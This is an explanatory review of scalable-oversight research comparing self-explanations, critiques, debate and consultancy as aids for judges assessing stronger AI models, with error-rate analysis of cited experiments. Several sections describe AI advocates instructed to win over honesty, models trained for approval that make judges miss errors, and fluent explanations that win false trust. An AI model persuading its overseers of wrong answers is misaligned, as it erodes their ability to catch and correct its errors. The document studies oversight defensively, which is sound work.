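# Opposing critique or the planner's own explanation: which helps human judges assess the answers and plans of stronger AI models

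## What the judge is shown and how accuracy is measured

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that asks how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their outputs, and users approve or refuse what the models propose. Both practices depend on people being able to tell good work from bad. When people cannot, researchers have tried showing them the model's own reasons for its answer, a second model's argument against it, or a debate between the two models.

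*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a conference organizer who must decide whether to accept a language model's claim that a schedule has no speaker or room conflicts. Suppose the model drew up the schedule, which breaks one of its 400 requirements, and the organizer has time to check only 20. Checking 20 at random would catch the fault one time in twenty. The model could explain how it built the schedule, but even a sensible explanation might not reveal the fault. If a second model found that a speaker was double-booked, it could name the session, and the organizer could confirm the conflict in a minute. But a second model could also object that the keynote will overflow its hall, and the organizer would then have to judge which model sounds right.

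The stronger model is called the planner, or the answerer if it only answers a question. The judge, who knows less, accepts or rejects the plan or answer. In many experiments, a weaker model stands in for the human judge.

### The aids

Without aid, the judge decides after seeing only the question or plan. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this direct question-answering and use it as the baseline that any aid should beat.

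A self-explanation adds the planner's own reasons, without a rebuttal. For example, the organizer might read that the model placed the busiest speakers first and then filled the rooms by size. A two-sided explanation presents arguments for and against an answer side by side, without an exchange between opponents. Often a single model writes both sides.

Consultancy adds a conversation in which one advocate argues for one answer and the judge may question the advocate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks the side, so the advocate is wrong about half the time. In open consultancy, the advocate argues for the answer it prefers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider this the cleaner baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Double consultancy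 uses two advocates for opposite answers, and neither sees or rebuts the other's arguments.

A critique points out faults in a given answer or plan, and the planner does not reply. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite positions and can answer each other before the judge decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both sides write at the same time for three turns each and told them to keep each turn under 100 words. Kenton and colleagues also tried an open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway.

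A debate gives the judge several things at once, including new facts, a case against the wrong answer and rebuttals, so an improvement over judging with no aid doesn't show which of them helped. Double consultancy lacks only the rebuttals, so comparing it with debate is one way to isolate their effect.

### Two ways to create a knowledge gap

An experimenter has to know the right answer to score the judge, but the judge must not know it. Carro and colleagues describe the usual design, called sandwiching, in which a nonexpert works on a task with an AI system and both are compared with an expert's performance. In practice, experimenters often replace the expert with an answer key, but they still need a way to make the judge less knowledgeable than the model.

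One method, suggested by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) in *AI safety via debate*, is to give the debaters a source that the judge cannot see, so that the debaters' extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. Many later studies use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The advocates read the text. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge sees the question, two possible answers and any passages the advocates quote, and software confirms that each quotation is genuine. The experimenter can easily control the gap in knowledge between advocates and judge, and can let another judge read the whole text to see how well an informed judge does.

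On hidden-text tasks, where the judge cannot see the source text, an advocate can help simply by giving the judge missing evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did better with debate than with no aid on these tasks. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where judge and debaters saw the same material. A gain on a hidden-text task may therefore be weak evidence that the same aid would help a judge who has every document but cannot follow the reasoning.

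The other method is to ask about topics outside the judge's expertise. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, either achieved a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy or never generated any plasma. Before reading any argument, people picked the true statement 48.49% of the time, about the same as guessing. This knowledge gap is closer to the one that matters in practice, though the questions are simple in structure and need no long chain of reasoning. No domain expert verified the statements.

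Both methods rely on an answer key. A plan's value depends partly on its stated consequences, which are the planner's claims about what will happen if someone carries out the plan. No answer key exists for these claims at the time of the decision.

### The case for an opponent

Irving and colleagues propose a game in which two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical matter.

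"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents advising a traveller on a holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, and has to weigh only this line of argument out of the very many that bear on the choice. Strong opponents choose the line most damaging to the other side, so if one side runs out of replies, that is evidence about how the arguments nobody made would have gone.

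An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the gain precise. Let H be a judge that can do only a polynomial amount of computation and returns true or false. Alone, the judge can settle a question q only by computing H(q). With one advocate supplying an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which is true when some argument makes the judge return true. With an opponent who may give any reply y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is true when some argument makes the judge return true whatever the reply. A self-explanation corresponds to x alone, and a critique adds y. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and with polynomially many turns and optimal play, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

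Irving and colleagues say explicitly that this is an analogy. Their one experiment used no human judge either. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, then had two programs that saw the whole image argue for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time on pixels the programs chose. With four pixels, its accuracy was 48.2% and 85.2%. In these tests, the program arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit at the start. When it didn't have to, accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%. Evidence picked by opponents can therefore be far more useful to a judge than evidence picked at random, at least when neither opponent can fake it.

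Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original version of the argument assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Another possible obstacle is that a dishonest debater may build an argument so tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. Michael and colleagues leave such obfuscated arguments for future work on harder questions. The 2018 claim also concerns debaters that have trained against each other until neither can improve. Kenton and colleagues, like Carro and colleagues, tested existing models without such training, so their results bear on debate as an aid to a judge and only indirectly on that claim.

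The main worry is the judge, because debaters win by getting the judge's vote, and truth helps them only as far as it sways that vote. Irving and colleagues suggest that a person who already believes a falsehood might keep believing it whatever the other side argues. They also doubt whether people can follow a dispute over unfamiliar concepts, and they concede that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

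An opponent can also do harm by leading judges to reject sound answers. Zhang and colleagues show how this can happen with a reviewer who rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check guards against false claims but also gives a true one another chance to fail. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake makes a good entry look bad, a flawless schedule passes all twenty checks only about 67% of the time. A critic that always finds something to criticize may have a similar effect. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, model judges were much better at resisting a wrong answer in open debate than in open consultancy, but slightly worse at accepting a right one.

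### Two error rates and the share of sound plans

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers or unsound plans that the judge accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers or sound plans that the judge rejects. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it mixes the two according to how many of the plans are sound. If s is that share, then

accuracy = s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − false acceptance rate).

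Signal detection theory in psychology has long made this distinction, separating missed signals from false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. Experiments in which the judge picks one of two answers often report accuracy alone, because a wrong pick both rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. When one of the answers is the planner's own proposal, rejecting a correct proposal and accepting a wrong one are separate errors, and their rates can differ.

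A single accuracy figure can hide how people are judging. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people whether they trusted plans for everyday tasks by GPT-3.5, now an old model. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed. Among the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor its execution, between 81% and 94% trusted each good plan, and between 79% and 90% trusted each flawed one. Averaged over the six tasks, these judges were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, because they trusted nearly every plan and half the plans were flawed.

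Plans labeled "flawed" varied in how often they failed. One combined two currency transactions into a single step, and the agent never completed the task without edits to the plan, yet 89% of the group trusted it. A plan for paying off a credit card was also labeled flawed, but the agent executed it correctly in 78% of cases, so the 79% who trusted it were roughly right about what would happen.

In a hypothetical example, judges who read a self-explanation accept 90% of sound plans and 70% of unsound ones. Judges who read a critique accept fewer of both, at 76% of sound plans and 36% of unsound ones.

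| | Self-explanation | Critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 24% |
| False acceptance rate | 70% | 36% |
| Accuracy if 50% of plans are sound | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 90% of plans are sound | 84% | 74.8% |

Judges are ten points more accurate with the critique than with the explanation in the first case and about nine points less accurate in the second, although the judges themselves have not changed. The two aids produce equal accuracy when roughly 71% of plans are sound.

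Accuracy is a doubtful guide in the second case because a judge who accepted every plan unread would score 90%, beating judges who used either aid. This would be pure deference, meaning adopting the model's answer without an independent reason to believe it, and the false acceptance rate would be 100%. The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. Out of 1,000 plans of which 900 are sound, judges with the self-explanation accept 70 unsound plans and reject 90 sound ones, while judges with the critique accept 36 unsound plans and reject 216 sound ones. The critique stops 34 more bad plans but loses 126 more good ones, which is worth it if accepting a bad plan does more than about 3.7 times the harm of rejecting a good one.

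Nobody can work out from accuracy alone how well an aid would work where sound plans are more or less common than in the experiment. Experimenters therefore have to report how often judges accepted flawed plans, how often they rejected sound ones, and what share of the plans they saw were sound.

Even those three numbers may not carry over to other settings. The example holds the error rates fixed while the share of sound plans changes, but real judges' error rates would probably change too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, knowing the proportions in advance. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. As cancerous cells became more common, misses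 fell and false alarms rose. If people who review plans behave the same way, those who mostly see sound plans will let through a larger share of the unsound ones than an experiment with an even split would predict. However, sorting cell images is very different from reviewing plans, and the size of the shift is unknown.

### Model judges and human judges

Kenton and colleagues used models instead of human judges throughout. Models cost less and let researchers try many more variations, but a model's verdicts are evidence about that model, and applying the results to people requires separate evidence.

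Carro and colleagues tested the step directly by showing people and weaker models debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a consultancy group's accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final accuracies could be chance. The rise from before to after the debate is the firmer result. Among model judges left to their own opinions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

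The difference may partly come from where the judges started. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the stronger model judges had little to learn from a debate, whereas the people began near chance. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that because developers tune models to answer questions directly, judging an argument between two other models may be unfamiliar to them. People have limits too, such as short attention spans and attachment to what they already believe. Researchers can instruct a model to hold a false belief, but any later change in its answer may partly reflect which instruction it follows.

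Human and model judges sometimes agree. As Carro and colleagues note, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate about a text the judges could not see helped both. But researchers could only learn this by testing people, and such tests are still scarce compared with tests on models. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by models.

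## The model's own explanation

People already judge many AI answers using the model's own explanation, because developers show users a summary of its reasoning or a justification it writes afterwards. How much the explanation helps depends on what the judge can do with it.

Suppose the model tells the conference organizer that the opening workshop is in Room 4 because 80 people signed up and no other free room seats that many. The organizer can check the sign-up count and the room's capacity in a minute, and if Room 4 holds only 50 people, the schedule has a fault. If the model writes instead that it considered every requirement and resolved all conflicts, the organizer has nothing specific to check. That claim may still make the organizer more willing to accept the schedule, even though it would read the same if the schedule were faulty.

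### Informing and persuading

An explanation that only persuades judges makes them more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. One that informs them widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. When half the answers are right, judges become more accurate only if that gap widens.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations whether or not the system was right, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), citing 2023 work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that over-reliance, or accepting AI output that is wrong, often reflects a rational trade-off.

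A rough version of the trade-off goes like this. If an answer is wrong with probability q, a check would catch the fault with probability d, and accepting a wrong answer costs L, then checking pays when

q × d × L > c,

where c is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers c or raises d by showing the judge where to look. A fluent one may also lower the judge's estimate of q without changing q itself, and the judge then has less reason to check at all.

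Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reached a similar view in 2023. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, because they rarely help the person verify the answer.

### Judges who cannot check the answer

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants would have to rely on the explanation. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each of them eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, had answered four of the eight correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 each time they were right. Because half the answers were wrong, a participant who made no mistakes would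 earn an average of only 12.5 cents more per problem than one who accepted every answer.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the long working text that the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw an explanation of up to 250 words supporting the answer, and a fifth saw a two-sided explanation with up to 250 words for the answer and 250 against. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered. Only the trace came directly from R1, so the supporting explanation is a substitute for the model's own.

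| Judges saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

(The accuracies in the paper's appendix differ from these by up to 1.3 points and fit the acceptance rates exactly.)

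Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. The gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones was as wide with the reasoning trace as with the two-sided explanation. Even the supporting explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8, as one would expect if it informed people a little as well as persuading them.

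Some of the confusion comes from their main measure, false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, not the share of wrong answers that people accept. False trust was 40.9% with the two-sided explanation, 41.9% with the trace, 43.9% with the supporting explanation and highest, at 47.3%, with no explanation. Yet they write in the introduction that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust over that baseline. In a footnote, they acknowledge the baseline's high figure and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

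The significance tests support a narrower conclusion. Palod and colleagues compared the two-sided explanation with each of the other conditions, using a regression that accounted for differences between people and between problems. Two of the twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance were significant. People were more accurate with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = .032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the supporting explanation as with the two-sided one (p = .017). The two-sided explanation did not significantly reduce false acceptance compared with the answer alone (p = .156), and people's accuracy with it did not differ significantly from their accuracy with the trace (p = .933).

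The researchers report no test of the trace or the supporting explanation against the answer alone, and they would also need those tests to show that only the two-sided explanation helped. Neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve comparisons. Without the regression's adjustments, judges were 7.3 percentage points more accurate with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The percentages for wrong answers are consistent with judges accepting 45 of 96 in one group and 52 of 96 in the other, a difference of seven judgments.

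There is some evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers with a two-sided explanation than with a one-sided one, weaker evidence that the two-sided explanation works better than showing nothing, and no evidence that it works better than the raw trace. If the acceptance rates stayed fixed, people would judge answers more accurately with the supporting explanation than with the two-sided one once more than about 64% of answers were right.

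Before seeing the AI's answer, participants also rated how familiar they were with each problem. On problems they said they could not solve, they were right 58.9% of the time with the trace, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation, 51.2% with the supporting explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. These cases are the most like a person overseeing a stronger model, and the supporting explanation left people roughly at chance on them. On problems that people thought they might solve with more time, they were most accurate with the two-sided explanation, at 64.0%. An objection may be most useful to someone who can partly follow it up, but this is a guess, and the subgroups are small.

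Participants' sense of how helpful an explanation was proved a poor guide to its value. They said the supporting explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the supporting explanation afterwards. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

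### Training models to please their judges

Palod and colleagues suspect that supporting explanations are so persuasive because developers train models to produce responses that people like. If human raters reward answers that look right, training will favour whatever makes an answer look right, even when the answer is wrong. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model for human approval raised the error rate of the people judging its answers.

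Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar effect at successive stages of training in two small open models, using language models as raters. The raters first judged each answer without an explanation. The answers then fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. The score is the rate of correct judgments after raters see the explanation, averaged over the four groups. Chance is 0.5. Because the groups count equally, a rater who accepts every answer also scores 0.5, even if the model is usually right, and easy cases don't outweigh hard ones.

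Training made the models much more accurate but hardly changed this score. On grade-school arithmetic problems, one model's explanations became less helpful for finding errors after preference training, which teaches a model to imitate the better-rated of two responses. Raters who had missed an error without the explanation caught it with the explanation 71.7% of the time before preference training and 60.2% of the time afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that greater fluency removed the cues that revealed wrong answers.

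Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to score lowest, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Fluency could again be the reason, or a strong model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Explanations may therefore help raters less when the answerer is strong than when it is weak, at least when the raters are models.

Zhu and colleagues also asked nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the model's justification and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgments out of 152. Seeing the justification raised the accuracy of model raters that had to answer immediately from 55.0% to 84.8%. The students could mostly solve the problems themselves, so the justification added little. A judge who can't solve the problem can gain much more from an explanation,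 but is also more likely to defer to it.

Adding new information to the justifications helped the model raters, but rewording them or having the model state its confidence did not reliably help. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had the model compare its solution with others it had generated and rewrite the justification to reflect any inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check. If people respond the same way, a human judge might do better with the underlying evidence than with a better-written argument.

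### Explanations against retrieved evidence

Several experiments make that comparison with people. In the best-known, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true, under one of five conditions. For each claim, GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia and wrote a short explanation of whether the claim was true.

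People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the retrieved passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The explanation looks like the better aid on overall accuracy and speed, but the comparison changes when Si and colleagues separate the claims that the model judged correctly from those it got wrong.

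| Judges saw | Accuracy where the model's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people sided with it 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. Those who caught the error often found it in the explanation itself. In one case, the model labeled as false a claim about the burial of Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, but then gave details that matched the claim. One participant wrote that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Even a wrong explanation can therefore be useful if it includes enough detail to expose a contradiction.

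Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly help. People given both took as long as those given only the passages, and where the model was wrong they scored 43%, between the scores for the explanation alone and the passages alone. These figures are based on few judgments, since each condition had 16 people and the model's verdict was wrong for only 22% of the claims.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern in a larger and more recent experiment. They showed 162 people facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three retrieved paragraphs, and the third saw a model's explanation but no source text. Accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation,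 and the differences were not significant. But people accepted 86.5% of the facts with the explanation, compared with 71.5% with the article and 64.7% with the paragraphs.

If R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted, the acceptance rate is 0.7R + 0.3W and accuracy is 0.7R + 0.3(1 − W), so W can be found from the difference between them. The false acceptance rate was about 26% with the article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. The false rejection rates were about 9%, 16% and 2%. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups, but their false acceptance rates differed by up to a factor of three. People with explanations were also just as confident as the others.

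The study's design may exaggerate the effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided case as an independent check. Users of real products could easily make the same mistake, but a clearly labelled justification might have persuaded fewer people.

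Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate, a task AI developers need done. Raters could search the web themselves. The researchers also built an AI assistant that searched for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They were most interested in 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, because a sensible system would send those to people and leave the rest to the AI. The assistant was right on about 60% of the 280 sentences.

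They showed different parts of the assistant's output to different groups of about 72 people. On the 280 sentences, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Of the nine forms of assistance, only showing the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, improved accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. These raters scored 79.3% where the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters, and did about as well as unassisted raters where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised the score to 86% where the assistant was right but made raters significantly worse than unassisted ones where it was wrong, and the gains and losses cancelled out overall.

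This was a hard test for explanations, because Jain and colleagues chose the cases where the assistant was most likely to be wrong. By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate. An aid tested on beginners may be useless or harmful to people who review AI output for a living.

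Evidence helps only if people read it. According to Palod and colleagues, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues therefore put two evidence documents inside their own task, one click away. The 208 participants, who checked claims with an AI system, named the evidence as their most useful source of information whether or not they saw an explanation, though they used the evidence less when they did.

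Warren and colleagues also ran a follow-up study, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. This result is the clearest exception to the pattern above. The study differs from the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where people with explanations had no source to consult, and from the one by Si and colleagues, where consulting the source meant reading ten paragraphs. Explanations may do little harm when checking takes little effort, as the inequality earlier in this section would predict.

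That condition will often not hold when the model is much stronger than its judge. The organizer can look up the size of a room, but a judge can't find a passage that shows whether a long proof is valid or a plan will work.

### When one model argues both sides

A two-sided explanation is meant to reduce deference without outside evidence. Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false, and showed people both explanations. People's accuracy rose significantly, from 35% to 56%, on claims where the one-sided explanation had been wrong, but fell significantly, from 87% to 73%, where it had been right. People did not do significantly better with both explanations than with the retrieved passages on either set of claims.

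On these figures, the two-sided explanation gives higher accuracy than the one-sided explanation only if the model's verdict is right less than 60% of the time, and here it was right 78% of the time. Palod and colleagues' results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Compared with a supporting explanation, their two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and of right answers by 6.3 points. In both experiments, showing the other side made people more sceptical of all the model's conclusions, and somewhat more sceptical of the wrong ones.

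Jain and colleagues found less benefit. In one condition, raters saw two full outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers call this debate, though neither side answers the other. These raters no longer did worse than unassisted raters when the assistant's own verdict was wrong, but they did no better when it was right, possibly because they ignored both texts. They were significantly less accurate than raters who saw only the evidence.

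A model that writes the cases both for and against an answer differs from an independent opponent, as the texts from these experiments show. In the case against R1's correct solution to an integral problem, DeepSeek V3 wrote that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, make a sign error or forget a factor of one half, but it did not claim that R1 had done any of these things. A judge who can't do the calculation learns nothing from such a list, because V3 could have written much the same one about a wrong answer.

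Judges can sometimes spot the wrong side because its argument is poor. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The opposing text cited proposals for future missions as evidence that other spacecraft had already been there, and argued that having 14 moons contradicts "more than 13". In about 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgments, the two sides had ended up agreeing, and people took the shared answer. This helps a judge, but only when the model is bad at arguing for falsehoods, and it wasn't always. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for wins, the supporting text asserted that he does, while the opposing text correctly put him fifth. Readers had only the two texts to judge from, and some believed the wrong one.

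People most often chose the side that sounded more convincing, which was the reason for about 42% of judgments. A more capable model could make both sides equally convincing, leaving the judge to guess. The model also writes both texts from the same knowledge, so any fault it fails to detect will be missing from the case against as well. A separate critic might detect that fault, particularly if its developers reward it for finding real faults. The models in these experiments were only instructed to write something for each side.

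## A single advocate, with its side assigned or chosen

Consultancy lets the judge question the model about the parts of its explanation that look weak, which a judge who only reads the explanation can't do. The conference organizer could ask which sessions were hardest to place, then press the model on its answer. The meaning of the judge's score depends on whether the experimenter assigns the model an answer to defend or lets it choose.

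### A session step by step

Kenton and colleagues published their session instructions, which they adapted from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Each question had one right and one wrong answer. They ran every question twice, and the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, defended the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. The consultant saw the question, both answers and its assigned side, and on hidden-text tasks it also saw the article.

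Before each turn, the consultant planned its argument in a section hidden from the judge. It then wrote up to 150 words for the judge. Its instructions were not to concede to the other side, and they included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

The judge, also a model, was told the consultant might be defending either answer. It read the opening argument and asked a probing question, and the consultant replied in whatever way best supported its side. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer.

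The judge's questions seem to have added little. When Kenton and colleagues cut the session to one round, so that the judge saw only the opening argument, accuracy did not change significantly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that Khan and colleagues also saw little difference between consultancy with and without questions.

### What a judge scores by always agreeing

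Suppose a judge accepts whatever the consultant says. If the experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer half the time, this judge scores 50%. If the consultant chooses its own side and is right 75% of the time, the judge scores 75%. A score of 70% is therefore respectable when sides are assigned evenly, but when the consultant chooses, the judge would have scored higher by always agreeing.

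If s is the share of questions on which the advocate is right, pure deference scores s. A judge who thinks independently gains by rejecting wrong answers and loses by rejecting right ones, and comes out ahead only if

share of wrong answers rejected > s / (1 − s) × share of right answers rejected.

The multiplier is 1 when sides are assigned evenly, 3 when the advocate is right 75% of the time and 9 when it is right 90% of the time. A judge who rejects 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones scores 65% with assigned sides and 77.5% with the 75% model, which beats deference in both cases. With the 90% model, the judge scores 85%, five points below deference. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a judge to improve on its accuracy, even if the remaining errors are the ones that matter most.

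Assigned consultancy, in which the advocate is told which side to argue, tests whether a judge can avoid being misled by an advocate that may be dishonest. Open consultancy, in which the advocate chooses its side, is closer to a planner defending its own plan, since a planner normally recommends the plan it prefers.

### The case for letting the advocate choose

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argues that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with the open version, even if they suspect the advocate of working against them. During training, the advocate picks a side and writes a justification, a nonexpert estimates how likely that side is to be right, and the estimate becomes the advocate's reward. After training, researchers take the advocate's choice on a new question as the answer, without having the nonexpert review each one.

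The argument for letting an advocate choose its side is that if truth is easier to argue for than falsehood, an advocate seeking reward will learn to choose the truth, whatever its motives. Let c_c be how convincing the best case for the correct answer is, and c_i the same for the incorrect answer. An advocate that knows both numbers will pick the correct answer if and only if c_c > c_i. Roger argues that assigned consultancy can beat chance only under the same condition, and that to be right every time it also needs a judge who can tell how convincing a correct answer should be. If both sides are equally convincing, an advocate that chooses its side can get the judge to accept a wrong answer every time, while assigned consultancy still gives the judge a 50% chance of being right.

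The argument depends on training the advocate to be convincing. Without that training, an advocate has no particular reason to pick the side that is easier to defend, and a hostile one could just pick the wrong answer. Roger notes that developers already train chat models in a similar way when they use human feedback.

He also describes cases where open consultancy should beat debate. Suppose c_c varies from question to question around a mean of ε, and c_i around −ε, both with a large standard deviation σ. A judge comparing the two arguments picks the more convincing one, which is correct with probability Φ(√2 ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that is about 56%. An open advocate that can't predict the variation does best by choosing the side with the higher mean, which is always the correct one. Open consultancy should also do better when only a long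 calculation can settle a mathematical claim. An advocate with an assigned side risks finding that the calculation supports its opponent, whereas an open advocate can calculate before choosing a side.

The 56% figure depends on the assumption that an argument is as convincing next to a rebuttal as it is alone. Akbir Khan, whose experiments supplied the instructions above, objected to this assumption in a comment on the post. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a nonexpert might accept either one from a lone consultant, whereas in a debate the judge has to compare them. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models but said it was unclear when, and for which tasks, the difference would start to matter.

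Another researcher, who had used evenly assigned sides in experiments, replied to Roger that they are meant to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each method, not as a way to use models in practice. If the model is already right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it scores 90%, which leaves little room for one method to outperform another. Recchia and colleagues add that even assignment gives an experiment equal statistical power to study right and wrong answers. With even assignment, 200 out of 400 judgments concern wrong answers. If the model chooses its side, only 100 do when it is right 75% of the time, and 40 when it is right 90% of the time. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for finding out whether debate works as intended.

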